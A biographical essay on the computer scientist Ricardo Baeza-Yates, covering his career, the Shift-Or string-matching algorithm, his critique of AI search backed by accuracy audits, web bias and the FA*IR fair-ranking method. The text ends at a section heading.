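# Ricardo Baeza-Yates: from search algorithms to responsible AI

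## Education, posts and honours, 1983 to 2026

Ricardo Baeza-Yates (born 1961) is a Chilean computer scientist who works on algorithms for searching text, on web search and, over the past decade, on the harm that software can do to people. His main field is information retrieval, the study of how to find the documents a person needs in a large collection. Search engines are its best-known product. He co-invented the Shift-Or algorithm, a fast method for finding a word in a text, and co-wrote the textbook *Modern Information Retrieval*. He ran research laboratories for Yahoo for ten years.

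Reporters and professional societies now tend to ask him about AI policy. In September 2026, the Chilean newspaper *El Mercurio* asked for his reaction to an essay by Bill Gates on the social effects of AI, and ran it under a title that translates as "AI has increased economic inequality and also the digital divide". Grupo de Diarios América also published the article, as *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*. His background in search is relevant to policy because people who build search engines effectively decide which pages millions of others see. They dealt with skewed data and contested rankings years before today's language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore generate text. He also came to AI through search. In a 2025 interview with Graells-Garrido, in *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley*, he dated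 his own use of AI to 2006, the year he joined Yahoo.

Baeza-Yates is a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest international computing society, and of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), its counterpart in electrical engineering. Each elects a small share of its members as fellows. He also sits on technology policy committees in both.

### Santiago, Waterloo and back

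Baeza-Yates took four degrees at the Universidad de Chile in Santiago between 1983 and 1986. His *Brief Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's in computer science, a professional degree in electrical engineering, and a master's in each subject. The Institute of Engineers of Chile gave him its prize for the best engineering student to graduate in the country in 1985. He told Graells-Garrido that he once tried to find out how many courses he could pass in a semester, and stopped after passing twelve without failing any.

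In 1986 he moved to the University of Waterloo in Canada for a doctorate under Gaston Gonnet. According to his *Detailed Curriculum Vitae*, he was a research assistant from 1987 on the New Oxford English Dictionary Project, which Gonnet led with Frank Tompa. The project was turning the dictionary into an electronic text, which would be of little use without fast ways to search it. His thesis, *Efficient Text Searching* (1989), dealt with that problem and included the Shift-Or algorithm. In the university's alumni notice, *PhD alumnus Ricardo Baeza-Yates receives 2025 ACM Luiz André Barroso Award* (2026), Raouf Boutaba, who directs Waterloo's computer science school, called the thesis "foundational" for text processing.

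After a few months as a postdoctoral fellow he went home, where he stayed for fifteen years. In an interview with ACM (2018) he recalled that only "a handful of people" there had doctorates in 1989. The main obstacle was a lack of money, which made research harder than it would have been elsewhere. But he argued that small changes had a large effect in such a place, and said he preferred this to being one more researcher in a large group.

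Baeza-Yates's detailed CV lists him as a professor from April 1995. This fits Graells-Garrido's statement that he became a full professor at 34, the youngest at the university to do so. His short CV gives 1993, which would make him 32 at most. He chaired the computer science department from 1993 to 1995 and from 2002 to 2004.

Baeza-Yates kept building search products while he taught. In 1992 he and Pablo Palma designed SearchCity, a Windows 3.1 program that he compares to Google Desktop, Google's later tool for searching files on a personal computer. A magazine named SearchCity the best Chilean software of the year, but it failed commercially. He told Northeastern University's news service, laughing, that he had spent his career "in the wrong place and too early". TodoCL, a search engine for Chilean websites that he founded and ran from 2000 to 2015, did better. By his figures, it indexed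 more than 100,000 sites and handled millions of queries a month. He also co-founded Raditech, a Spanish company that offered specialised search as a service and ran a Spanish web search engine. Another Spanish firm bought Raditech in 2007.

In 2002 he founded the Center for Web Research at the Universidad de Chile and directed it until 2005. The Chilean government's Millennium Nucleus programme funded the center. By his account, this was the first large grant for computer science in Chile.

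### Computing in Latin America

Baeza-Yates was president of the Chilean Computer Science Society for most of the years from 1992 to 1998. From 2000 to 2004 he was president of CLEI, the Latin American Center of Studies in Informatics, an association of more than 60 computer science departments in 14 countries. During the same four years he coordinated applied electronics and informatics for CYTED, a programme of scientific cooperation among Spain, Portugal and Latin America.

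Some of the work was more basic than these titles suggest. The detailed CV lists a 1993–1994 project to support electronic networks in Bolivia and Peru, UNESCO computing courses in six countries, and a master's programme in Cochabamba, Bolivia, which he coordinated for the Universidad de Chile from 1996 to 1999.

He also co-founded two research meetings, according to Pompeu Fabra University's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates, professor of Engineering at UPF* (2026). SPIRE, the String Processing and Information Retrieval Symposium, covers his specialities. The Alberto Mendelzon Workshop covers databases and research on the web. Regional meetings like these matter most to students and young researchers who cannot easily afford to travel to North America or Europe. He also told Graells-Garrido that he had organised two conferences aboard a ship bound for the San Rafael glacier in southern Chile.

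Baeza-Yates's short CV lists 32 doctoral graduates, half of them women, and 23 master's graduates, 30 per cent of them women. He told Graells-Garrido that the even split among the doctorates was deliberate affirmative action, but that it was hard to maintain because his doctoral students at the time were three men and one woman. One former student, Gonzalo Navarro, stayed in Santiago and also became an ACM Fellow, in 2022, according to Universidad de Chile's *Reconocimientos*.

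Pompeu Fabra University goes further and credits Baeza-Yates and his colleagues with giving rise to Chile's technology sector, nicknamed "Chilecon Valley". That is probably too generous, because a start-up scene also needs investors, customers and public money. The university offers no evidence that separates the researchers' contribution from these, though the graduates and the meetings are easier to trace.

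### Barcelona, Yahoo and NTENT

In December 2004 Baeza-Yates moved to Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona on an ICREA research professorship, which the Catalan government funds to attract researchers. He founded the university's Web Research Group, now called the Social and Responsible Computing Research Group. After a year he went part-time in both Barcelona and Santiago because Yahoo had hired him.

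He worked for Yahoo from January 2006 to February 2016, for most of that time as vice-president of research for Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute* (2025) credits him with establishing laboratories in Barcelona, Haifa, London and Santiago. His own claim is smaller and more likely to be right. He says he started and led the Barcelona and Santiago laboratories, and supervised Haifa from its opening in 2008 until 2012 and London from its opening in 2012 until 2014 or 2015 (his own pages give different years). According to the supercomputing centre, his teams had 150 people at their largest.

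The laboratories did applied research on web search, advertising and what a company can learn from records of its users' behaviour. His patents from this work include one on caching posting lists, which a search engine uses to find the documents that contain a given word. Keeping the right lists in fast memory lets the engine answer more quickly and with less computation. Another patent covers a method for extracting relations between words and ideas from logs of past queries. A third covers a method for predicting which app a phone user will open next. Baeza-Yates reports an accuracy above 90 per cent for the underlying algorithm, which won the best-paper award at Yahoo's main internal technical event in 2014. That year he moved to the company's headquarters in Sunnyvale, California, and he spent his last months there as chief research scientist.

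From June 2016 to June 2020 he was chief technology officer of NTENT, a Californian company that sold semantic search, which uses the meaning of a query as well as its words. He told ACM that, because people type a few ambiguous words, the software was meant to predict what task the person wanted to carry out, rank the plausible tasks, and then rank the answers within each. He also ran the company's research subsidiary in Barcelona from April 2017 until the end of 2020.

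### Northeastern University

From 2018 to 2020, Baeza-Yates worked half-time for Northeastern, a Boston university, directing the graduate data science programmes at its Silicon Valley campus. He was director of research at the university's Institute for Experiential AI from January 2021 to March 2025. The institute consults for and partners with outside businesses, and he liked working between academia and industry. Its executive director, Usama Fayyad, was a former colleague from Yahoo.

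During these years responsible AI became the main focus of his public work. This is his preferred term for AI whose makers answer for its effects. He told Northeastern University's news service that it puts the burden on the people who create the technology rather than on the user. He had begun lecturing on bias while at NTENT, and at Northeastern he joined several bodies that advise on AI policy.

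### Where he works now

Many biographies of Baeza-Yates stop in early 2025, and a good number are wrong as a result.

On 27 May 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain's national centre for high-performance computing, announced him as director of its new AI Institute. He was to set up and run the institute, get more than 320 AI researchers from separate groups to work together, and coordinate international projects. He would also help manage the centre's AI Factory, an initiative to give companies access to advanced AI.

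The appointment lasted three months. On 25 August the centre announced that he would not continue, in a statement preserved as AIwire's *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025). The centre thanked him and said both sides had agreed to this because of "unfulfilled mutual expectations", which it did not specify. The decision took effect on 31 August. It is unclear how much of the job he had begun to do. The centre wrote that he had directed the institute since May, but Graells-Garrido, writing before the split, expected him to start in September. His short CV lists no post between Northeastern, which he left in March, and Stockholm, where he began in September.

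The Stockholm post is a part-time professorship at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, funded by the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a Swedish research programme. He told the University of Gothenburg, in *AI-researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates new honorary doctor*, that it was a guest professorship and would bring him to Sweden for six months over two years. His KTH staff page, *Ricardo Alberto Baeza-Yates*, still listed him as a visiting professor in September 2026.

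By April 2026 he had also returned to search, as search chief scientist at You.com, an AI search company in San Francisco. He still held that title in the notice for a talk on 10 August, *Generative AI and Its Impact on Education and Mental Health*, from The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS). The same notice confirms his part-time professorships at KTH, Pompeu Fabra and the Universidad de Chile. TU Wien DIGHUM's speaker page, *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, adds current, apparently unpaid ties to Chalmers, Gothenburg, Waterloo and Northeastern, where he is now a visiting professor.

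His other company is Theodora AI, a Chilean start-up he co-founded with the lawyer María José Martabit. *El Mercurio* described him as its chief scientific officer in September 2026. The firm's software looks for biased wording in what companies publish, on grounds such as gender, age, disability or nationality, and recommends changes. Microsoft's *Theodora AI's patented technology on Azure helps companies fight hidden biases* (2025) reports that the software has found more than 100,000 biases in over 50 organisations. Microsoft sells Theodora its computing, and the story advertises both companies. The count also doesn't show how many of the flagged phrases a careful reader would call biased.

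### What the honours were for

Most of his honours are for his work on search or for building institutions, rather than for his views on AI. ACM made him a fellow in 2009 for his contributions to algorithms and information retrieval. IEEE also made him a fellow in 2011, citing more broadly his contributions to the development of computer science. In 2018 the Scientific Computing Societies of Spain and the BBVA Foundation gave him their national award for applied research and for bringing research into industry.

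Chile's National Prize for Applied and Technological Sciences, which he won in 2024, is a partial exception. It recognised both his academic career and his ethical view of how people use AI, according to Pompeu Fabra University's *Ricardo Baeza Yates, wins the 2024 Chilean National Award* (2024). The state awards the prize every two years, and he was the first computer scientist to win it. A photograph in Martínez and Gutiérrez's *Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Premio Nacional de Ciencias Aplicadas y Tecnológicas 2024* shows President Gabriel Boric presenting it. He had been nominated before, and he told Northeastern University he guessed that twenty years abroad had held him back and that public excitement about AI had helped in the end. He told Graells-Garrido that the prize and his election as a full member of the Chilean Academy of Sciences in 2023 were a sign that Chile now accepted computing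 as a mature science, and joked that the department could drop "science" from its name.

The University of Gothenburg made him an honorary doctor in October 2025, his first such degree.

Sources give different totals for his publications and patents. Baeza-Yates claims 13 granted patents and more than 650 research publications, including nine books, with more than 58,000 citations in Google Scholar and an h-index of 92 (92 of the works have at least 92 citations each). Pompeu Fabra credits him with "more than 500" articles and 14 patents. The differences are small and may be due to when each count was made and what it included as a publication.

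In April 2026 ACM announced that Baeza-Yates had won its Luiz André Barroso Award for 2025. The award goes to researchers from historically underrepresented communities who have made fundamental contributions to computer science. Barroso was a Brazilian engineer who pioneered the design of the modern data centre. ACM honoured Baeza-Yates for his work on algorithms and retrieval and for leading a research community across Latin America. Its president, Yannis Ioannidis, singled out his belief that the region's countries would do better by cooperating. The award comes with $40,000, funded by Google, and another $10,000 for a charity of the winner's choice.

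## Search algorithms, the textbook and his view of AI search

### The Shift-Or algorithm

String matching is the problem of finding every place where a pattern of m letters occurs in a text of n letters. The obvious method is to line the pattern up with each position in the text and compare the two letter by letter, which can take about m × n comparisons. By the 1980s programmers had two well-known faster methods. The Knuth-Morris-Pratt method reads through the text without ever going back. The Boyer-Moore method compares from the end of the pattern, which often lets it skip several letters of text at a time.

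*A New Approach to Text Searching* (Baeza-Yates and Gonnet, 1989) presented a simpler method, called Shift-Or. A search may have several partial matches going at once. If the pattern is "ababc" and the last four letters read were "abab", those four letters match the first four of the pattern, and the last two also match its first two. Shift-Or stores all these partial matches as bits in one machine word, the 32 or 64 bits that a processor handles in a single operation, and updates them together.

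Baeza-Yates explained the idea to ACM in terms of automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them as letters arrive. A non-deterministic automaton can be in several states at once. It needs only about as many states as the pattern has letters, but updating them one by one is slow. A deterministic automaton is in one state at a time and runs fast, but it may need exponentially more states for complicated patterns. He and Gonnet realized that a single bit could record whether a state of the non-deterministic automaton is active, and that the processor can update a whole row of bits as quickly as one.

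Before reading the text, the program builds a mask T[c] for every letter c in the alphabet. The mask has m bits, with the lowest (rightmost) bit standing for the first letter of the pattern, and it has a 0 wherever c occurs in the pattern and a 1 everywhere else. A second row of m bits, D, holds the state of the search. Bit i of D is 0 if the last i letters read are the same as the first i letters of the pattern. D starts as all 1s, because nothing has matched yet. For each letter c of the text, the program then computes:

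D ← (D shifted left by one) OR T[c]

The shift turns every partial match of length i into a candidate of length i + 1. It also brings a 0 into the lowest place, so a new match can begin at any letter. The OR leaves a 0 only where both rows have one, so it removes every candidate that c does not extend. A 0 in the highest of the m bits means the whole pattern has just matched. Using 0 rather than 1 for a match saves an operation at each step, because a left shift brings in a 0 automatically.

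For example, the pattern could be "aba" and the text "ababa". The letter a is in the first and third places of the pattern, so T[a] = 010. The letter b is in the second, so T[b] = 101. D starts at 111.

| Letter read | D after the shift | Mask | New D | Partial and full matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 110 | 010 | 110 | "a" |
| b | 100 | 101 | 101 | "ab" |
| a | 010 | 010 | 010 | "aba" (full match) and "a" |
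| b | 100 | 101 | 101 | "ab" |
| a | 010 | 010 | 010 | "aba" (full match) and "a" |

Matches end at letters 3 and 5 and share the middle "a". The program needs no special rule for the overlap because, after the third letter, D holds both the finished match and the start of the next one.

If the pattern fits in a machine word, each letter of text takes a small, fixed number of operations, so the running time is proportional to n. Faro and Lecroq (2010), in *The Exact String Matching Problem*, give the general running time as O(n⌈m/w⌉), where w is the number of bits in a word and the brackets mean rounding up. Few people search for a pattern as long as 200 letters, which would need four 64-bit words and roughly four times the work.

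In the 1989 tests, Shift-Or had a clear advantage only on short patterns. Baeza-Yates and Gonnet searched a text of 50,000 characters a hundred times for prefixes of the word "kinematics". For "ki", the better version of Shift-Or took 10.4 seconds, Knuth-Morris-Pratt 19.0 and a fast form of Boyer-Moore 35.2. For the full word, Boyer-Moore took only 10.0 seconds, because a longer pattern lets it skip further, while Shift-Or took 10.5. The choice of word helped Shift-Or slightly, because that version first scans for the pattern's opening letter, and k is rare in English.

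Shift-Or is also easy to extend. To let a position in the pattern accept several letters, such as P or p, the program puts a 0 at that position in each of those letters' masks. The search itself runs as before. Earlier methods for such patterns were mostly theoretical.

Matching with errors takes more bits. Baeza-Yates and Gonnet replaced each bit with a small counter and the OR with addition, so each counter holds the number of letters that differ so far. If two differences are allowed, a search for "mismatch" finds "miscatch" and "dispatch" but not "respatch", which has three. Patterns must be shorter, because a 32-bit word has room for only eight four-bit counters, one per letter. This version handles only substituted letters, so it would not find "mismatch" if the second m were missing from the text. In 1991 Sun Wu and Udi Manber added insertions and deletions by keeping one row of bits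 for each number of errors allowed, and built the method into agrep, a search program for Unix.

Baeza-Yates and Gonnet had reinvented the basic method, unaware from the usual literature on searching that it already existed. Bálint Dömölki had published the exact-matching version in 1964, in work on syntax analysis, and R. K. Shyamasundar extended it in 1977. Baeza-Yates and Gonnet extended the method to letter classes and mismatches, and gave evidence that it was fast in practice.

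That started a line of research. Faro and Lecroq found that almost half of the string-matching algorithms proposed in the previous ten years used bit-parallelism, which means packing many states into a computer word. Biologists have also used such methods, and *Bridging Classical and Quantum String Matching* (2025) adapts them for quantum computers.

### *Modern Information Retrieval*

Shift-Or reads every letter of the text, which is practical for a file but far too slow for the web. Baeza-Yates and Gonnet recommended it for text in a computer's main memory, or for small blocks that a rough index had already picked out. A web search engine builds a much more detailed index in advance, listing every word with the documents that contain it. It then has to rank the matching documents, which may number in the thousands.

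These are central subjects of *Modern Information Retrieval*, which Baeza-Yates wrote with the Brazilian computer scientist Berthier Ribeiro-Neto and first published in 1999. The book covers mathematical models of relevance, ways to measure the quality of results, query languages, indexing, the web, multimedia and digital libraries. The second edition, from 2011, is much longer. Web search was a large industry by then, and the book has separate chapters on web crawling, text classification and search inside companies.

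The book is one of the standard textbooks in the field. Academia Europaea, a European scholarly academy, describes it as a best-seller, and the Association for Information Science and Technology named the second edition its book of the year in 2012. People sometimes call it the most used textbook in the field, but that is hard to establish, since neither the description nor the award shows how many courses use it. It also has a strong rival in *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008) by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, which is free online.

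Even the second edition came out before language models changed the field. In *From Semantic to Predictive Search*, a 2025 talk to search marketers, Baeza-Yates said he had published a collection of chapters that year to update the textbook.

### Query suggestions at TodoCL

TodoCL, his search engine for Chilean websites, let him try research ideas such as query recommendation on ordinary users. People type very few words into a search engine, and two people who want the same thing often choose different words. An engine that can detect that their queries are similar can suggest each person's wording to the other.

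He told Graells-Garrido that he did this with clustering, in which a program sorts items into groups by similarity without anyone labelling them first. An engine can describe each query by the pages people opened after typing it, rather than by its words, because the interesting cases are queries with no words in common. Queries that lead to similar pages go into the same group, and when somebody types one, the engine suggests others.

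Baeza-Yates counts this as a public benefit, though he gave no figures for how many people followed the suggestions. It is a modest use of prediction, and it is safe because people can recognize a useless suggestion and ignore it.

### His objection to AI search

Search engines have long had to estimate what a query means. In the 2025 talk, Baeza-Yates gave the example of "bond", which could mean the films, a financial product, a chemical bond, a street in London or a kind of paper. A good engine estimates how likely each meaning is and mixes its results accordingly. Since about 2015, engines have also used neural networks to turn queries and documents into vectors, long lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which words appear. The engine treats a document as relevant if its vector points in nearly the same direction as the query's. Because this is slow, a typical system first uses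 older methods to pick the best hundred or two hundred documents, and the neural network reorders only those.

He criticizes the next step, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system retrieves documents as before, but then passes their text to a language model, which writes an answer. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many of its results pages, work this way.

He told Graells-Garrido that RAG works well in very narrow settings but can go wrong in more open ones, and that a field like health requires great care, since "predicting answers is not the same as retrieving information". In the talk he was blunter and called RAG "a bad patch" for the problems of language models. He argued that the search engine has usually found the answer before the model starts writing, so the model only saves the user the trouble of reading, and it may get the answer wrong because it generates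 text instead of copying the right passage. He would use language models for other jobs in search, such as expanding queries and summarising results. In the longer term he wants hybrid systems that combine neural retrieval with stored knowledge and logical reasoning.

Summarising results is a large part of what RAG does, so he probably needs to distinguish between a summary shown alongside the documents and one that people read instead of them.

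His best argument is about trust, and he credits it to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. He told Graells-Garrido that a search engine that is wrong 1 per cent of the time is worse than one that is wrong half the time. People will trust the first completely and won't notice its errors, since very few experts know the right answer to a hard question. In the talk he made the same point with a figure of 95 per cent accuracy, and asked the audience whether they would take a lift that worked 99 per cent of the time.

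In February 2023, ChatGPT produced biographies of Baeza-Yates that were full of false details, and one said he had died. The details were plausible, and he was probably the only person who could have checked them all.

In the same talk he said that a classic semantic engine might learn to handle about 95 per cent of queries, and that this was good enough for most people. I think the two cases differ, though they sound contradictory. Someone who wanted a James Bond film and gets chemistry knows at once that the engine guessed wrong, but nothing in the result alerts someone who gets the wrong year for an event.

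Taken literally, though, the 1 per cent claim is hard to defend. If nobody checks the better engine's answers, it misleads people in 1 search out of 100. The worse engine gives 50 wrong answers in 100, so it does less harm only if its users catch more than 98 per cent of them, which is difficult when the questions are hard. A weaker and much more plausible claim is that greater accuracy helps less than it seems to, because people check less. If an engine's errors fall from 15 in 100 to 9, but users go from catching half of them to catching a sixth, it misleads as many people as before.

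### How often AI search is wrong, and who checks

The error rates of 15 and 9 per cent come from a test of Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches, which Oumi, an AI start-up, ran at the request of The New York Times. The newspaper's article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). The overviews were right 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google had moved them to a newer model, Gemini 3.

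Over the same months the overviews became harder to check. In October, 37 per cent of the correct answers included something that the linked pages did not fully support, and by February 56 per cent did. Oumi calculated that only 39 per cent of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources.

One of the errors fits Baeza-Yates's complaint exactly, because the system retrieved the right source but generated a wrong answer. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system found and linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction.

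Google objected that the test questions came from a benchmark, built by its competitor OpenAI, that contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of their usual scores on Google's own corrected version. That addresses the mistakes but not the more serious objection, because the benchmark consists of difficult factual questions and many everyday searches are easier. Oumi also sells tools for detecting unsupported claims, used AI models as judges, and checked those judges by hand only on small samples.

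The article's most quoted number, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, calls for even more caution. It seems to be based on all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year producing an overview. Only about 18 per cent did in the browsing data behind *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). At that rate, the same calculation gives about 9 million wrong answers an hour, and fewer if ordinary questions are easier.

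*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a larger audit covering 55,393 queries, found that the cited pages failed to support 11 per cent of the claims in the overviews, compared with Oumi's figure of about a third. The two studies used different questions, and Oumi checked each claim only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a claim drawn from another part of the same page could count as unsupported.

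News seems to be harder. In October 2025 the EBU (2025), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, published a study with the BBC of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. It found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 per cent of the answers. The full report found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent, most often with sourcing. For answers based on the BBC's own material, that share had fallen to 37 per cent, from 51 per cent in an earlier study. The study tested chat assistants rather than search pages, but news is a very open subject, and the results support his view that RAG fails in open settings.

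So the systems are accurate enough for people to trust them, but they still make errors often enough to matter. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that users very rarely click on the sources an overview cites. This is the most direct evidence for Baeza-Yates's worry, but some users may check by opening an ordinary result further down, and many questions aren't worth checking. The data are also observational, so they cannot establish that the overviews caused the behaviour. His argument depends on people checking less as accuracy rises, and testing that would require varying the error rate and observing what users do.

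The best reply from defenders of AI search is that he compares it with carefully weighing ten sources, when most people without an overview would open one of the first results, largely because it came first, and believe it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. Retrieval also seems to be more than a patch. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 per cent of the time when it worked alone, and the company says that overviews do better because they draw on search results first. Oumi's 9 per cent is consistent with that, although the two tests may not be strictly comparable.

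This reply is strong on accuracy but weaker on checking. For a routine question, an overview may well leave the average user better informed than a quick click would. But Google tells users in small print to double-check the answers, which is poor advice if the links beside a correct answer often fail to support it. Google could fix this and keep generated answers by showing only claims that the cited page contains. Baeza-Yates would still object that the convenience makes people lazy, even if the system were always right, but that objection doesn't depend on error rates.

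He made these criticisms in 2025, and by April 2026 he had a commercial interest in the question as search chief scientist at You.com. The company's website, *Search and inference for AI*, offers software developers web search for their AI systems, as well as generated answers and research. The job is compatible with his view that language models need better retrieval, and You.com gains if customers share that view, but the company also sells the kind of product he warned about.

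## How he came to study bias, and what he found

Search users favour the first results partly because those results are better and partly just because they come first. The second tendency is called position bias. It matters to search companies because they use clicks to judge and improve their rankings, and can mistake the effect of a result's position for a sign of its quality. Baeza-Yates told Graells-Garrido that position bias first got him interested in bias. He then moved on to demographic differences, such as what men and women, or Europeans and South Americans, search for.

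Graells-Garrido wrote in 2025 that Baeza-Yates began this work more than 15 years earlier, while at Yahoo. Baeza-Yates took it public in 2016 with the opening keynote at the Web Science conference in Hannover. According to a conference blog post, snurb.info's *Web Science and Biases in Big Data* (2016), he argued that all data have some bias built in, that processing and interpretation add more, and that researchers were wrong to generalise from Twitter users to whole populations. He told ACM that he started giving the talk to make people aware of these biases.

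In 2017 he gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture on the same subject, and in June 2018 *Communications of the ACM* published his article "Bias on the Web". By then he was talking about ethics as well as measurement, and that month he told Luna that designing algorithms carries an enormous ethical burden (*El diseño de algoritmos tiene una carga ética enorme*, 2018).

### The cycle, step by step

The article argues that biases on the web feed one another in a cycle. A hypothetical example is a pair of equally good online guides to the same mountain walk. A prolific blogger in the capital wrote guide A, and someone who lives near the mountain and rarely posts wrote guide B.

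The circle starts with the data. A small number of people write much of what is on the web, which Baeza-Yates calls activity bias. He and Diego Saez-Trumper measured it in a 2015 study, whose abstract appears in infoDOCKET's *Research Paper* (2016) and challenges the idea of the "wisdom of crowds". The 2018 article gives these figures:

| Site | Dataset | Who produced half the content |
|---|---|---|
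| Facebook | 2009, almost 40,000 active users | 7% of active users (posts) |
| Amazon | 2013, larger than the Facebook set, exact size not given | 4% of active users (reviews) |
| Twitter | 2011, 12 million active users | 2% of active users (tweets) |
| English Wikipedia | Registered editors, year not given | 0.04%, or about 2,000 people (first versions of entries) |

The first three figures leave out people who only read, so the shares of all users would be even smaller. In Vienna he called the pattern on Twitter a "tyranny of the minority", according to TU Wien Informatics' *Bias in the Web*, and told silent readers that they could not complain if they didn't write.

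These measurements are old, and they don't show that the concentration did any harm. Baeza-Yates thinks it was good for Wikipedia, because those 2,000 people got the encyclopedia started. The Wikipedia figure also depends on what one counts. In 2006 the programmer Aaron Swartz measured how much text each edit changed in several articles and concluded that less active users had written much of the content. Baeza-Yates doubted that 4 per cent of people would write half the Amazon reviews without being paid. Amazon began a campaign against paid fake reviews soon after the study came out, which fits his suspicion but doesn't show how much of the concentration such reviews explain.

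Links between websites are skewed too. The number of links from Spanish websites to each foreign country has a correlation of more than 0.8 with Spain's exports to that country, excluding a few countries that had sold the use of their web domains. In the example, guide A picks up more links than guide B because its author knows more people who run websites.

Algorithms then learn from these data. In a 2016 experiment, a program picked up bias from the American news it used to learn word associations. When researchers asked it for analogies to "she" and "he", it produced pairs such as nurse and surgeon. Baeza-Yates reserves the term "algorithmic bias" for bias that the algorithm itself adds. His example is a photo site that suggests tags. People accept the suggestions and invent fewer tags of their own, so the program gradually loses the human data it needs. Poor sampling can add more errors.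 A search engine that counts links as a sign of quality will rank guide A first, although the two guides are equally good.

The page layout widens the gap. Anything left off the page gets no clicks, which is called presentation bias, and results near the top get more clicks because of where they are, which is called position bias. Suppose guide A is the first result and guide B is the second. In 100 searches, people look at A 90 times and B 45 times, and they click on each guide a third of the times they look at it. A gets 30 clicks and B gets 15. An engine that counts raw clicks will score A twice as high, but dividing clicks by looks gives one third for both. Engineers can correct for position in this way if they have a good estimate of how often people look at each place.

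That correction can't help a page nobody has seen. The usual solution is to mix new items into the top recommendations for some users and learn from what they do. This costs money in the short run, because some of the new items will be worse than the ones they replace.

Users also have their own biases. The article cites Ryen White's finding that people tend to choose search results that agree with what they already believe. If guide A calls the walk easy and most readers hope it is, they will prefer A for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Users also move their ratings towards other people's.

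Finally, the search results affect the data the engine uses next. A personalised engine learns from these clicks and shows each reader more of the same. Other bloggers search for the walk, find guide A and quote it, so the next crawl finds more pages that repeat A. Baeza-Yates and his colleagues found in 2008 that about 35 per cent of the content on the Chilean web was duplicated, and they could trace which pages had copied from which.

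That figure shows that people copy a great deal, but not that search rankings decide what they copy, which the feedback loop depends on. The article supports that step with an imagined blogger, much like the one here. The concentration of authors, the skew in links and the copying are measured, and the article cites experiments on how people choose results. The claim that these effects repeatedly reinforce one another is a plausible argument, but the separate measurements can't show how strong the reinforcement is or whether it eventually levels off.

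### FA\*IR, a fairer ranking

One remedy he worked on deals with rankings of people. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), which he wrote with five others, is meant to stop a ranking from pushing down members of a protected group, such as women or people with disabilities.

They started from searches on XING, a German careers site. Among the first 40 results for "economist", 27 per cent were women, but only one of the first ten was a woman. A recruiter who stops reading early therefore sees a much smaller share of women than one who reads on, so the method tests every prefix of the list, meaning the first result, the first two, the first three and so on.

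The test compares each prefix with a series of weighted coin tosses. Let p be the smallest acceptable share for the protected group. If every place went to that group with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding x or fewer members in the first n places would be:

F(x; n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to x

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of n. A prefix fails if this chance is no greater than a chosen significance level, α. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the sums come out like this:

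| Places | Members of the group | Chance of so few | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12.5% | Pass |
| 4 | 0 | 6.3% | Fail: needs 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 10.9% | Pass |
| 7 | 1 | 6.3% | Fail: needs 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 14.5% | Pass |
| 9 | 2 | 9.0% | Fail: needs 3 |

Three members in nine places are enough, even though the target is a half. The test rejects only shortfalls that chance would rarely produce.

A long list is tested many times, so even a fair one is likely to fail at least once by chance. The full method lowers the threshold for each prefix until a fair list has only a 10 per cent chance of failing any of the tests. For a list of 100 with p = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.02, and the first compulsory member moves from fourth place to sixth.

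To build the list, the program sorts the protected candidates and the others separately by score. At each place, it checks whether the minimum requires another protected candidate. If so, it takes the highest-scoring one left. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring person left from either group. Candidates within each group therefore stay in order of score.

The researchers tried this on four sources of data. The first was COMPAS, an American questionnaire used to predict whether offenders will reoffend, and they ranked people from the least likely to the most. The others were German credit ratings, scores generated from the real distribution of results in the SAT (an American college admissions test), and three XING searches. They measured quality with NDCG, a standard metric that gives the top places the most weight and equals 1 when the list follows the scores.

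| Data and protected group | Length of list | Group's share before | Share after | NDCG | Largest fall in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | 1,000 | 25% | 46% | 0.9858 | 319 |
| German credit, under 35 | 100 | 24% | 50% | 0.9913 | 30 |
| German credit, under 25 | 100 | 9% | 15% | 0.9983 | 7 |
| SAT, women | 1,500 | 49% | 57% | 0.9996 | 365 |

On the XING lists, which the team reordered with a score of its own, the method had nothing to change at the chosen targets.

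Because NDCG is a kind of average, a tiny loss of quality can conceal large drops for individuals. In the COMPAS test, one person ended up 319 places lower. Zehlike and colleagues report these drops so that readers can see how the rule affects individuals. Their method usually lost less quality than an earlier one by Michael Feldman and colleagues, but part of that advantage may come from making a smaller change. On the COMPAS data, their method raised the share of African Americans to 46 per cent, while Feldman's raised it to 51 per cent.

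NDCG also treats the original scores as correct. Critics say COMPAS overstates the risk that African Americans will reoffend. If they are right, some of the measured loss comes from correcting that error.

### What counts as bias, and who decides

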